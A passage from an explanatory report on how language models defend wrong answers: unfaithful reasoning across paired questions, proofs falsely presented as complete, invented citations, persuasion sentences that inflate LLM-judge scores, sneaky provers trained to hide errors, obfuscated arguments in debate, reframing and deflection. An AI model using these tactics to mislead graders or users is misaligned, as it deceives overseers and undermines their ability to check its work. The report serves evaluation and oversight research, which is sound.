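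Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models without planting anything in the prompts. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions like the one about the river, in which one answer must be "yes" and the other "no", and put each question to every model ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points higher on one question than on the other, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on that whole type of question, and its errors went in the direction of that lean. Random errors rarely meet all three conditions.

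| Model | Pairs with unfaithful reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before instruction training | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, after instruction training | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with brief extended reasoning | 0.04% |

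The best models rarely did this in 2025, and the lowest rates may not mean much, because Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, which is more than the rate for several models. The higher rates are too large for ambiguity to explain. The Llama result suggests that training on human approval is not the only cause, because the model without that training had the higher rate.

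Models made the same answer fit both questions mainly by changing the facts, such as giving the same film two different release dates, or by switching to a different kind of argument, as in the river example. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, the median share of pairs with only changed facts was 52%, and the median share with only a switched argument was 18%.

Rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, so the changed facts may have an innocent explanation. That doesn't explain the pairs where the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. Arcuschin and colleagues also found early signs of the bias in the models' internal activations before the reasoning began, which fits Cox and colleagues' finding that a model can settle on an answer before it starts to reason. Arcuschin and colleagues do not claim to have established the cause.

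More reasoning did not always help. With a small reasoning allowance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 27.1% of the questions at least once in ten attempts, because it lacked information. With the largest allowance, it did so for only 6.5%. For some questions it instead wrote a longer argument with invented reasons for "yes" or "no", and its rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs outside paired questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports many more cases, found by changing an input and testing whether the answer changes too. In some, the chain of thought contains no false statement about the model's reasons but leaves out important parts of the decision.

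An evaluator can use the same method by asking the reverse question in a new conversation. If a model says "no" both times, at least one argument is wrong. But consistent answers prove little, since both can be wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly consider reading a chain of thought more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones.

### Proofs presented as complete

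Proofs are a strict test of reasoning because a single gap invalidates them. A problem from the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, asks for which positive integers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for *n* = 1. For *n* = 2 it tried one set of numbers, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every *n* greater than 1.

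The answer, *n* = 1, is correct, but the model had examined almost nothing. For *n* = 2, a real proof can use divisibility by 3. The equation forces *a* and *c* to be multiples of 3, and then *b* must be one too. Dividing all three by 3 gives a smaller solution, and repeating the argument gives smaller solutions forever, which is impossible for positive integers. For *n* = 3 and above, a similar argument works with 2 in place of 3.

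Arcuschin and colleagues call this an "unfaithful illogical shortcut", and looked for it only in solutions with correct final answers. Models without extended reasoning used such shortcuts about 17 percentage points more often than their reasoning counterparts. When the researchers showed the strongest models their own steps in a separate conversation, the models classified them as clearly illogical, much as GPT-4 had recognised its own false claims about flights. These cases are not defences of wrong answers, but they show that a model can claim "careful examination" it did not do, and the claim would look the same if the answer were wrong.

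In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in proofs written by 11 reasoning models. Each model made four attempts at the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, and experienced competitors graded the proofs. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven models scored under 5%.

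Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 admitted that it could not give a rigorous proof. The prompt may have encouraged the claims of success, because it required a full proof, warned that skipped steps would lose marks and did not mention admitting failure.

In its proofs, o3-mini often skipped an essential step by calling it "trivial". Claude 3.7 proved a claim for one coefficient of a polynomial and then applied it to all of them. Other models checked a few small numbers and asserted that the pattern held in general. In all four of its attempts at the last problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro filled a gap by citing works that the graders could not find.

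Other language models were poor at catching these gaps. Given a marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini awarded one model's proofs an average of 23.8 points out of 42, while human graders gave them 1.2.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because AI systems have since produced major mathematical proofs. The way the earlier proofs failed is still instructive, because a reader could not have told from a model's confidence which ones were correct.

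### Do people notice when a conclusion does not follow?

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested whether the logic of an explanation matters to readers. They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI system's verdict on each headline, with or without an explanation, and could change their rating. Some verdicts were deliberately wrong. GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing sentences such as "This is TRUE because…", so it was defending verdicts it had been given rather than its own answers.

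A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation by a further 0.72. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation.

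Danry and colleagues also classified each explanation as logically valid or invalid. Their 2024 preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, includes an example of an invalid step. The headline is that the television network Newsmax plans to expand to capitalise on support for Donald Trump. The reasons given for believing it are that Newsmax has supported Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Both claims could be true without the network planning any expansion.

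For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid, about as much as explanations had raised it on average. So some people seem to notice when a reason doesn't support its conclusion. For true headlines, the validity of the arguments against them made no significant difference to belief.

The evidence on validity is limited. The experiment compared different explanations of different headlines, rather than valid and invalid versions of the same explanation. It used only 28 deceptive explanations, roughly seven in each group. A few unusually implausible headlines could have produced the difference.

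One of the preprint's examples shows that answer keys can be wrong. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and labels an explanation about matte black paint as honest and one that says the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange. The mistake is in a set of trivia questions, so it does not affect the results for headlines.

### Why length protects an error

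Suppose an argument has 50 steps, one of which is wrong, and a rater has time to check five. If the rater picks the steps at random, the chance of checking the wrong one is 5 in 50, or 10%. In general, if *f* of *n* steps are wrong and the rater checks *k*, the chance of finding at least one error is:

1 − C(*n* − *f*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* steps from *n*. With five wrong steps instead of one, the chance rises to 42%. A spot check is therefore much less likely to catch an argument with one mistake than an argument with several. To have a 90% chance of finding a single error, the rater would have to check 45 of the 50 steps.

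Finding five good steps should reassure the rater very little. If half of all such arguments contain one error, the chance that this one does falls only from 50% to 47%. The calculation generously assumes that the rater recognises an error on reaching it. It also assumes that the rater chooses steps at random. Real raters may go straight to a step that seems doubtful, but that helps only if the wrong step seems doubtful.

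Long or difficult answers may also change how people judge. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several chatbots' answers in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers. The researchers changed the tasks and the scoring method between rounds, and the evaluators may have grown tired, so it's unclear how much of the shift density caused.

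### Errors that nobody can find

One proposed remedy is *debate*, in which two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. In the recursive form, the debaters split a claim into smaller claims, choose one to dispute, and repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can check. If an honest debater can lead the judge to the false step, the judge can reject a long argument without checking all of it.

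Debate fails if the honest debater can't find the false step either. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported in 2020 that this had happened in debates between people about physics problems. It calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrates it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors are extremely hard to find. A mathematical test shows that the number is not prime. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by choosing a suitable number *X* and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above *X*. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to know something about the factors to say which. The honest debater can therefore say only that the argument contains a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest argument.

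Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because a judge could learn that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They worry more about a general method, in which the dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right and has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater argues for the claim, then repeats the process many times. The result is a large argument with several substantial false assumptions, and even the debater doesn't know where they are.

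A judge can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones are long too. In the physics experiments, two honest arguments had each reached about 30 steps with less than half of their branches written out. At the points where the debaters finally disagreed, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when random checking would find an error, either because the argument is small enough or because it would take many errors to make it fail. They base this on their own experience of a limited set of debates, not on a measured rate.

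*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes debate rules that do not require anyone to find the error. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and the other, Bob, only estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick one estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could give both claims low probabilities. Alice doesn't know which claim is false, so she can't reliably show that either estimate is unreasonable, and her argument fails.

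They prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computing power than she does. However, some correct arguments also fail, because an honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not change the verdict. An argument that depends on fifty independent steps can be unstable. If each step is 99% likely to be true, the conclusion is about 61% likely, but if Bob lowers each estimate to 98%, it drops to 36%. Software tests can provide a stable argument, since many tests together may show that a program works even if no single one is decisive.

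The result is theoretical and leaves open how many real questions have stable arguments that a model can find. An earlier version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Some of the authors later found and corrected the error.

### Training a model to write convincing mistakes

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write solutions that are easy to check. In each round, they trained a small "verifier" model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then trained a much larger "prover" model against it in two roles. The "helpful" prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions, and the "sneaky" prover for convincing it with wrong ones.

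The reward depended on how a solution's verifier score compared with the average for that problem. If a wrong solution scored 0.8 above average, the sneaky prover earned 0.8, while the helpful prover would have lost 0.8 for the same text. Any solution that scored no better than average earned −1, whether it was right or wrong. The sneaky prover was also instructed to add a flaw, supposedly as a study aid, and to keep it from being obvious. It was therefore defending wrong answers on instruction, and training favoured its most convincing defences.

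The early mistakes were crude. In one solution to a problem about a lemonade stall, the sneaky prover speculated about whether the seller's relatives had put pressure on him. In later rounds the errors were confined to smaller parts of the solution, as in the paint problem. GPT-4 rated the validity of small portions of each solution, and the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed very low, as would happen if a solution had one bad step and was otherwise sound. Some late errors were still easy for a person to spot. When the prover had to count the days from 1 November to 28 February, it wrote that November has 11 days, then subtracted 11 from 28 and got 14. The small verifier still gave the solution a high score.

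People given one minute per solution caught a comparatively high share of the sneaky prover's errors, but the share fell over the rounds. This was a pilot study with only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month. They may have become tired or improved with practice, so it is unclear how much harder the later errors were to catch.

The evidence on the remedy is better. In the main experiment, 75 people made 15,983 judgments, with 45 seconds per solution. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as its training progressed. When Kirchner and colleagues instead rewarded a model only for correct answers, it solved more problems, but people found its solutions harder to judge. Making solutions easier to check therefore reduced the model's accuracy somewhat. The researchers suggest avoiding this by having one model solve the problem and another write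 up the solution for people. They tested only school arithmetic.

### What a proof checker can settle

In mathematics, a model can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean or Isabelle, and a program then checks that each step follows from accepted rules and earlier results. The program checks all the steps of a 50-step proof as strictly as those of a short one, and confident wording doesn't affect the result. Petrov and colleagues object that a formal checker rejects a mostly correct proof over a minor slip. This matters when measuring a student's or a model's partial progress, but not when an evaluator only needs to know whether the proof holds.

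By late 2026, formal checking had become part of major AI results. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Models had also scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by September, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That score is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a checked proof, because FrontierMath grades only final answers.

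A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the reader thinks it does. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A model could therefore prove that a company's income minus its costs is never below zero, and the checker would accept the proof even though companies can lose money. Someone has to read the definitions and the final statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof. They also have to confirm that the model has not added assumptions or left a placeholder where a step should be.

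A formal statement may also cover less than the original question. The Yang–Mills proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, about a "mass gap", was still open in late November.

Most arguments that evaluators read are not mathematical proofs, and a checker can verify only the parts that can be stated formally. For the road with the speed cameras, it could confirm that twelve crashes minus seven is five, but not that the cameras prevented those five crashes.

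## Appeals to authority, expertise and consensus

An evaluator who cannot check each step of an argument may ask whether someone competent accepts its conclusion. This is often sensible. Most people believe that smoking causes cancer because doctors and health agencies say so, and few have read the studies. A model can exploit this habit by claiming that an expert, an institution or most people agree with its wrong answer.

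### Good and bad authorities

If someone asks whether false morels, a poisonous mushroom, are safe to fry fresh, a model could answer no and add that the Finnish Food Authority tells cooks to boil them first and throw away the water. This appeal to authority is legitimate because the model names the agency, food safety is the agency's job, and anyone can look up its advice.

A model defending a wrong answer might invent a mycologist who calls fresh false morels harmless. Searching for the name will usually show that it is made up. A name search is less useful when the model attributes an invented claim to a real person, as with the Australian estimate credited to Robert Kiley, because it confirms that the person exists. The evaluator then has to look for the statement itself.

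The model might also misquote a real authority, for example by writing that the Finnish agency accepts false morels as food. That is close to the truth but leaves out the agency's instruction to boil them first, so an evaluator can catch the error only by checking the original advice.

An appeal to an expert in another field is harder to dismiss, because the credentials and the quote may both be genuine. A famous heart surgeon may really have called the mushrooms harmless, but a surgeon's training doesn't cover mushroom toxins.

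The phrase "many experts say" doesn't identify anyone a reader could ask. Agreement can be strong evidence if a survey or joint statement documents it. The people must also have reached their views independently, so ten websites that copied the same recipe count as one source.

A model can also falsely claim expertise, as in "As a toxicologist, I can confirm", but an evaluator who knows that a model wrote this can ignore it. Writing like a specialist may have a subtler effect. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) recorded models' internal activations for correct answers written in a professor's style and in a high school student's style, with no mention of who was speaking. When they subtracted the difference between the two from the activations, the models followed fewer wrong answers endorsed by a "board-certified physician". Models therefore seem to represent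 an expert's style and title in partly the same way. An answer in specialist prose might gain some of the credibility of a credential without claiming one, although the experiment did not test this.

### Seven ways to flatter a grader

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested how persuasive sentences with no bearing on correctness affect the scores LLM judges give to wrong maths solutions. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors for up to 100 questions from each of six problem sets. The researchers then added a sentence using one of seven persuasion techniques, and 14 LLM judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5. The table covers four of the judges (Qwen 2.5 14B, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o), which gives 24 combinations of judge and problem set for each technique.

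| Technique | What the added sentence claims | Score rose, out of 24 | Average rise where it rose | Average change over all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge gave similar solutions high marks before | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | The writer took care and deserves fair treatment in return | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | A logical model would naturally approve | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
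| Authority | A maths expert checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The judge is perceptive enough to see the solution's merit | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | About 93% of people agree | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | The writer did their best in hard circumstances | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues report the average rise only for cases where the score went up. The last column averages all the changes they list, including the falls, and by that measure claims of majority support slightly lowered scores.

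The effects are small. A 2.5% rise on a score of 3.5 is less than a tenth of a point. Even without persuasive sentences, the judges were generous, giving these flawed solutions average scores between 2.58 and 4.40. Some of this credit was legitimate because the instructions also rewarded clarity and completeness, so the scores can't be converted into a false positive rate.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most resistant to authority and majority claims. A sentence about an expert's approval lowered GPT-4o mini's scores on all six problem sets and GPT-4o's on five. The claim that 93% of people agreed lowered GPT-4o's scores on all six, by 2.6 to 6.5%. GPT-4o did raise its scores on five of the sets when the sentence appealed to reciprocity. At the other extreme, the small Llama 3.2 1B raised its scores by 52.9% on one set after reading that an expert had approved the solutions. That set had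 only 40 problems, and the model's scores on the other five rose by only 2.6 to 5.2%, so the 52.9% rise probably reflects a quirk of that set.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that larger models are not much safer, which holds for the seven techniques together. For authority alone, however, the average rise in the Qwen 2.5 family was smaller in larger models. It was 8.6% for the 1B model, 5.4% for 3B, 3.4% for 7B, 1.4% for 14B and 0.9% for 72B.

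Techniques worked better in pairs. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, the authority and majority sentences each raised scores by an average of about 1.4%, but together they raised them by 6.4%. Persuasion may also affect direct comparisons between two solutions, though the evidence is weak because it is a five-point change on 100 problems. When the same judge compared pairs of solutions to those problems, one set won 36% of the time without help and 41% with an expert's endorsement.

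Hwang and colleagues tested two simple defences, and neither fully worked. Telling the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion reduced the effect of some techniques, including consistency and pity, but not identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to increase the inflation, because the judge often used the persuasive sentence in its justification. Both defences were tested on only one judge and one problem set, so they may work better elsewhere.

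### Invented citations and newer judges

A more recent test suggests that invented citations are a bigger problem than one-line endorsements. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave judges 500 pairs of answers to factual questions. The wrong answer in each pair had fabricated citations, institutions and scholarly jargon, while the right answer was plain. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

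| Judge | Ordinary instructions | Warned about authority cues beforehand | Reviewed its own verdict for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Gemma 4 did no better than chance. The experiment had no version in which both answers were plain, so it can't show exactly how many errors the citations caused. But the judges did much better, choosing correctly 92 to 99% of the time, when Yin and colleagues drew on the same question set and made the wrong answers assertive and the right ones hesitant. The judges probably knew most of the answers, and the false scholarship misled them. Jargon and extra detail may have contributed as much as the invented names.

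The warning corrected 62 of Opus 4.6's 106 errors, while a later review corrected 28. In a typical failed review, the model identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still judged its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

This result is more encouraging than Hwang and colleagues' experiment, in which the defences failed. The models were newer, and the warning described the specific trick instead of persuasion in general, but an evaluator can write such a warning only after anticipating the trick.

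### How much a source changes a model's answer

Other experiments, in which models answered questions themselves, help explain why a judge might give way. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models answered exam questions accompanied by one sentence endorsing a wrong option, with no reasons. They adopted that option more often when the sentence credited an expert, a textbook or several agreeing sources than when it presented the option as the user's own belief. They also followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher.

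This is partly reasonable, since a textbook is usually right. In a further test, where half of the suggested answers were correct, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a credible source's answer 98% of the time, compared with 27% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 was harder to mislead, but it also rejected many good corrections. Shapira and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure both how often a model is misled and how often it rejects good corrections, because making a model less deferential can also make it stubborn.

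The endorser's rank also matters. Mammen and colleagues added a line endorsing a wrong option to medical exam questions and varied who the endorser was. An eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 54.3% of the questions correctly without the line. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when the endorser was a first-year medical student and by 35.6 points when the endorser was a board-certified physician. The model also became more confident in its answers.

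Mammen and colleagues found that reasoning models were about as susceptible to endorsements as other models. That finding is doubtful because they read the answers directly from the models' output probabilities, which seems to have given the models no chance to reason. The DeepSeek model they tested scored only 27.6% on algebra questions without any endorsement, which is low for a reasoning model.

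*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested which sources 13 open models trusted on invented facts, such as a fictional person's date of birth. Academic titles had only a weak effect, but a doctorate gives nobody special knowledge of such facts. The models generally trusted governments over newspapers and newspapers over individuals. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse these preferences, so models can mistake repetition for independent agreement.

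An authority label doesn't always make a message more persuasive. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, gave six models repeated arguments against correct answers, sometimes presenting the speaker as a supervisor. On general knowledge questions, the label lowered Llama 3.3-70B's resistance from 45.3% to 31.6% but raised Mistral 7B's from 8.9% to 27.4%.

### Do models notice the wrong expert?

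Some mismatches between a speaker and a subject lower the speaker's credibility with models. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) attributed obscure, pseudo-profound statements to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. Models usually judged the spiritual leader more credible. The spiritual leader lost credibility when the statements used physics vocabulary, but the scientist's credibility changed little with vocabulary. Scientists may therefore keep much of their credibility when they speak outside their field.

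Citations from another field can also work against the persuader. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, attached real and fabricated citations to true and false claims, then tested seven models. Fabricated citations raised every model's error rate on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, they reduced errors in Llama, Claude and GPT models but increased them in Gemma and Phi-4 models. Citations from an unrelated field were often more disruptive than those from the right field, and journal prestige made no consistent difference.

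Some rejections of true claims may reflect reasonable suspicion, since half of the fabricated citations came from a different field, and a strange source can make a claim look like a trick. But a model that rejects claims because their sources seem strange, without checking the claims themselves, will also reject correct answers.

### Why models rarely cite authority for wrong answers

These results suggest that a model could sometimes gain by citing an authority. But when Ajwani and colleagues told models to defend wrong answers, the models appealed to authority in at most 5% of their explanations.

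The type of question is probably part of the reason these explanations cited few authorities. They concerned everyday common sense and whether one sentence follows from another, and there is no expert opinion to cite on a question like the one about two boys and their pebbles. Models may cite authorities more often on subjects with recognised experts, as in the argument about imported medicines that cited the WHO.

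The prompts also left little room for sources. For the common-sense questions, the model could write at most three sentences supporting its option, one sentence against each other option, and a short conclusion. This format encourages comparison between the options. Ajwani and colleagues found that other prompts also produced convincing defences, but did not report whether those defences cited more authorities.

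Models might also avoid names because names are easy to check, but that can't be the whole explanation, because appeals to what most people think were equally rare and name nobody. A better explanation may be that the kind of claim Hwang and colleagues inserted is unnatural for a model to make. Nobody has reviewed an answer a model has just written, so a model that cites an expert's approval has to invent the review.

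The labelling may also hide some appeals to authority. One of the lists of techniques that Ajwani and colleagues used had a separate category for persuasion based on evidence, so a cited study could be counted there instead of under authority. Repeating the experiment with medical or legal questions, and with enough space for references, would help separate these explanations.

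## Changing the question and shifting the burden of proof

A model can defend a wrong answer without inventing an expert by arguing for it as the answer to a slightly different question, one for which it would be right. Ajwani and colleagues call this *reframing* and describe it as subtly altering how a question is interpreted, for example by focusing on ambiguous words. Every fact in the argument may be true and every step may follow, so an evaluator may find the error only by comparing the argument with the question.

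A related tactic is to shift the *burden of proof*. Whoever makes a claim normally has to support it, but a model using this tactic treats its answer as correct until the evaluator disproves it.

### Redefining a word

Ajwani and colleagues used a question about what the government sometimes has too much of. The intended answer is "control", but they told ChatGPT to argue for "trouble". It argued that governments sometimes have too much trouble handling disputes and other problems, which can impede progress. But having trouble handling a problem means finding it difficult, while the question is about something the government has in excess. The defence in the pebbles example similarly changed the meaning of "neutral" to "leaves something out".

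An evaluator can expose this by asking, "Would the person who wrote the question accept this meaning?" In the pebbles example, the task defines its labels, so the evaluator can look up the answer. But the question about the government has no definitions, and "trouble" isn't an absurd reply to it. Ajwani and colleagues deliberately picked wrong options that were only slightly worse than the right ones.

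### Narrowing or widening the scope

Suppose someone asks whether a company cut its carbon emissions last year, and a model answers yes because the company's offices emitted 30% less. If factory emissions rose by more than office emissions fell, the answer is wrong. This resembles cherry-picking, but the model has also changed the subject from the company to its offices.

A model can defend a wrong answer by widening the scope of the question. For example, when asked whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy, it might reply that millions of adults take it without harm. The evaluator can ask whether the evidence covers the same people, places and period as the original question.

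A wider scope is sometimes appropriate. Yeo and colleagues interviewed a participant who thought about drone regulation mainly in terms of privacy, such as hidden cameras, but became more supportive of registering and testing pilots after reading about collisions with aircraft. Collisions are a good reason to regulate drones, so the argument was relevant. Widening the scope is a fault when the question already sets the scope, as the question about pregnancy does.

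### Moving to a future nobody can check

Yeo and colleagues found that some arguments persuaded people by moving the discussion from the present to a distant future that they could not check. One participant opposed a ban on selling petrol cars because of short-term problems with dealers' stock, but changed their mind after the model emphasised long-term environmental damage and the lack of alternatives. Another participant said this kind of argument is more persuasive "because no one knows the future".

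The same move can protect a plainly wrong answer. An evaluator might ask whether a program meets a specification, and the model might reply that its design will prove more adaptable over the next decade. The evaluator can ask what they could check today that would show this claim to be wrong. If there is nothing to check, the argument gives them no reason to accept the answer now.

Some questions are about the future, and a forecast can be specific enough to test. "Electric cars will make up half of new sales by 2030" will turn out to be true or false, but "history will vindicate this policy" may never be settled.

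The interviews covered policy questions with no answer key, so a participant who changed their mind had not necessarily made a mistake.

### Asking the critic to disprove it

Another argument in Yeo and colleagues' collection dismisses the side effects of a petrol car ban as mostly speculation and ends with the question of whether there is time to wait for a perfect era of electric cars. It contains no evidence that the side effects are small, yet it leaves anyone who disagrees to prove that they are large. The closing question also makes asking for evidence look like a dangerous delay. Yeo and colleagues group this with the appeal to an unknowable future as "Uncertainty Exploitation", one of the two most persuasive strategies in their experiment. People who said they knew more about a topic resisted this strategy better.

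A model can also shift the burden of proof more simply, for example by claiming that a supplement cures colds because no study has shown that it doesn't. The evaluator should ask what evidence supports the answer.

Failing to disprove a claim does count for something if the search would probably have exposed a false one. Suppose an evaluator thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and their search would expose it with probability *d* if it were false. If they find nothing wrong, the probability that it is true rises to:

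1/(2 − *d*)

Suppose an evaluator thinks an answer is 50% likely to be correct, then looks for an error and finds none. That probability rises to about 91% after a thorough search that would catch 90% of false claims, but only to 53% after a quick look that would catch 10%. An evaluator with three minutes is often closer to the second case, so "you haven't shown that I'm wrong" should barely change their mind.

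### Switching to another topic

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) distinguishes three ways to respond to a claim without engaging with it, and illustrates them with the claim that Argentina won the 2022 men's football World Cup.

| Tactic | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whataboutism | Points to someone else's wrongdoing | France's win in 2018 was controversial too |
| Ad hominem | Attacks the person who made the claim | The speaker has never followed football |
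| Red herring | Brings up a loosely related topic | The bigger question is whether Qatar should have hosted |

None of the three replies affects the result of the final, so they all fail the test "If all of this is true, does it change the answer to the original question?"

A model can drift away from the question, which is harder to notice than a complete change of subject. *RankJudge* (2026), a system that generates test conversations for LLM judges, includes "evasion" among the flaws the judges should catch. An evasive answer might dwell on related material, or give an exact number for a minor result while glossing over the main one, and it looks reasonable to someone who is skimming.

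An evasive answer can also be free of factual errors. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) uses a model to detect evasion and instructs it to judge only whether an answer addresses the question, not whether its background details are correct. One of its questions is when an English chemist who discovered thallium died. An answer with the wrong year is a hallucination, while one that describes the chemist's work but gives no year is evasive, even if the description is accurate.

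Automated classifiers sometimes mistake relevant-sounding talk for an answer. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a program that sorts politicians' replies to interviewers and failed to recognise some refusals. In a 1992 interview, for example, a politician refused to answer and said that the interviewer seemed interested in assigning blame. The program classed the reply as ambivalent, possibly because it treated the remark about blame as partly engaging with the question.

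### Why fuzzy categories help

To reframe a question, a model needs a word or boundary it can shift. "Neutral", "safe" and "best" all have imprecise meanings, and an evaluator may not notice when a model shifts one. Ajwani and colleagues observed informally that abstract questions produced more convincing defences of wrong answers, so they left out some of the concrete questions. Their automated labeller detected reframing in over 90% of the explanations about whether one sentence follows from another, compared with about half of the explanations for common-sense questions.

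Ajwani and colleagues also tested models on problems with no ambiguous words, asking each model to find a path to a different endpoint in a simple branching diagram. When they replaced the informative labels with random characters, every model except GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo dropped to zero as the diagrams grew. They take this as a sign that models rely on wording when they can't handle the structure of an argument. The evidence is indirect because the task asked models to find a correct solution rather than defend a wrong one.

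Models have much less room for these tactics when the evaluator can calculate the answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had models argue for assigned answers to questions with two options. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days was half its final size. The right answer is day 9, since the starter doubles once more by day 10, but some models had to argue for day 5.

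Day 5 would be correct if the question were which day is halfway through the ten, but the other person can expose this switch by doubling the starter once. Models assigned day 5 gave up their position in 54% of conversations, whereas models made no concessions on 11 of the 30 questions. Jones and colleagues suggest that some false positions are harder to maintain coherently. Models also used calculations less often when arguing for false answers than for true ones.

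The evaluator has to be able to do the check, and a question about numbers does not guarantee that. Another of their questions asked whether 0.999…, with the nines continuing forever, equals 1. It does, but arguments for the false answer were more successful. Someone defending the false answer can treat 0.999… as a process that keeps approaching 1, when it is a single fixed number. Few people can refute that as easily as they can calculate the doubling of a sourdough starter.

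Tests of computer programs are similarly hard to reframe, because the model's description of a failed test doesn't change the result. The model can still argue that the test doesn't reflect what the user wanted. A number can also depend on an unstated definition. An unemployment rate of 5%, for instance, may leave out people who have stopped looking for work. The evaluator therefore has to check that the test or number measures what the question is about.

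### Deflection on request

DeflectBench measures whether models will change the subject when asked to. Kanke put each of 80 claims into 15 prompts, which asked for whataboutism, an ad hominem attack, a red herring, a choice of the three or an unspecified deflection. The claims were split evenly among true claims, widely held opinions, contested claims and false claims. Four models answered each combination five times, which produced 23,990 valid responses. Two LLM judges scored the responses without knowing which model or prompt had produced them.

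DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 almost never refused. For the other two models, the wording of the request made an enormous difference.

| How the request was worded | Claude Opus 4.7 refused | GPT-5.5 refused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a named fallacy | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| The same, for a political campaign | 85.2% | 100% |
| The same, to manipulate an opponent | 66.2% | 99.9% |
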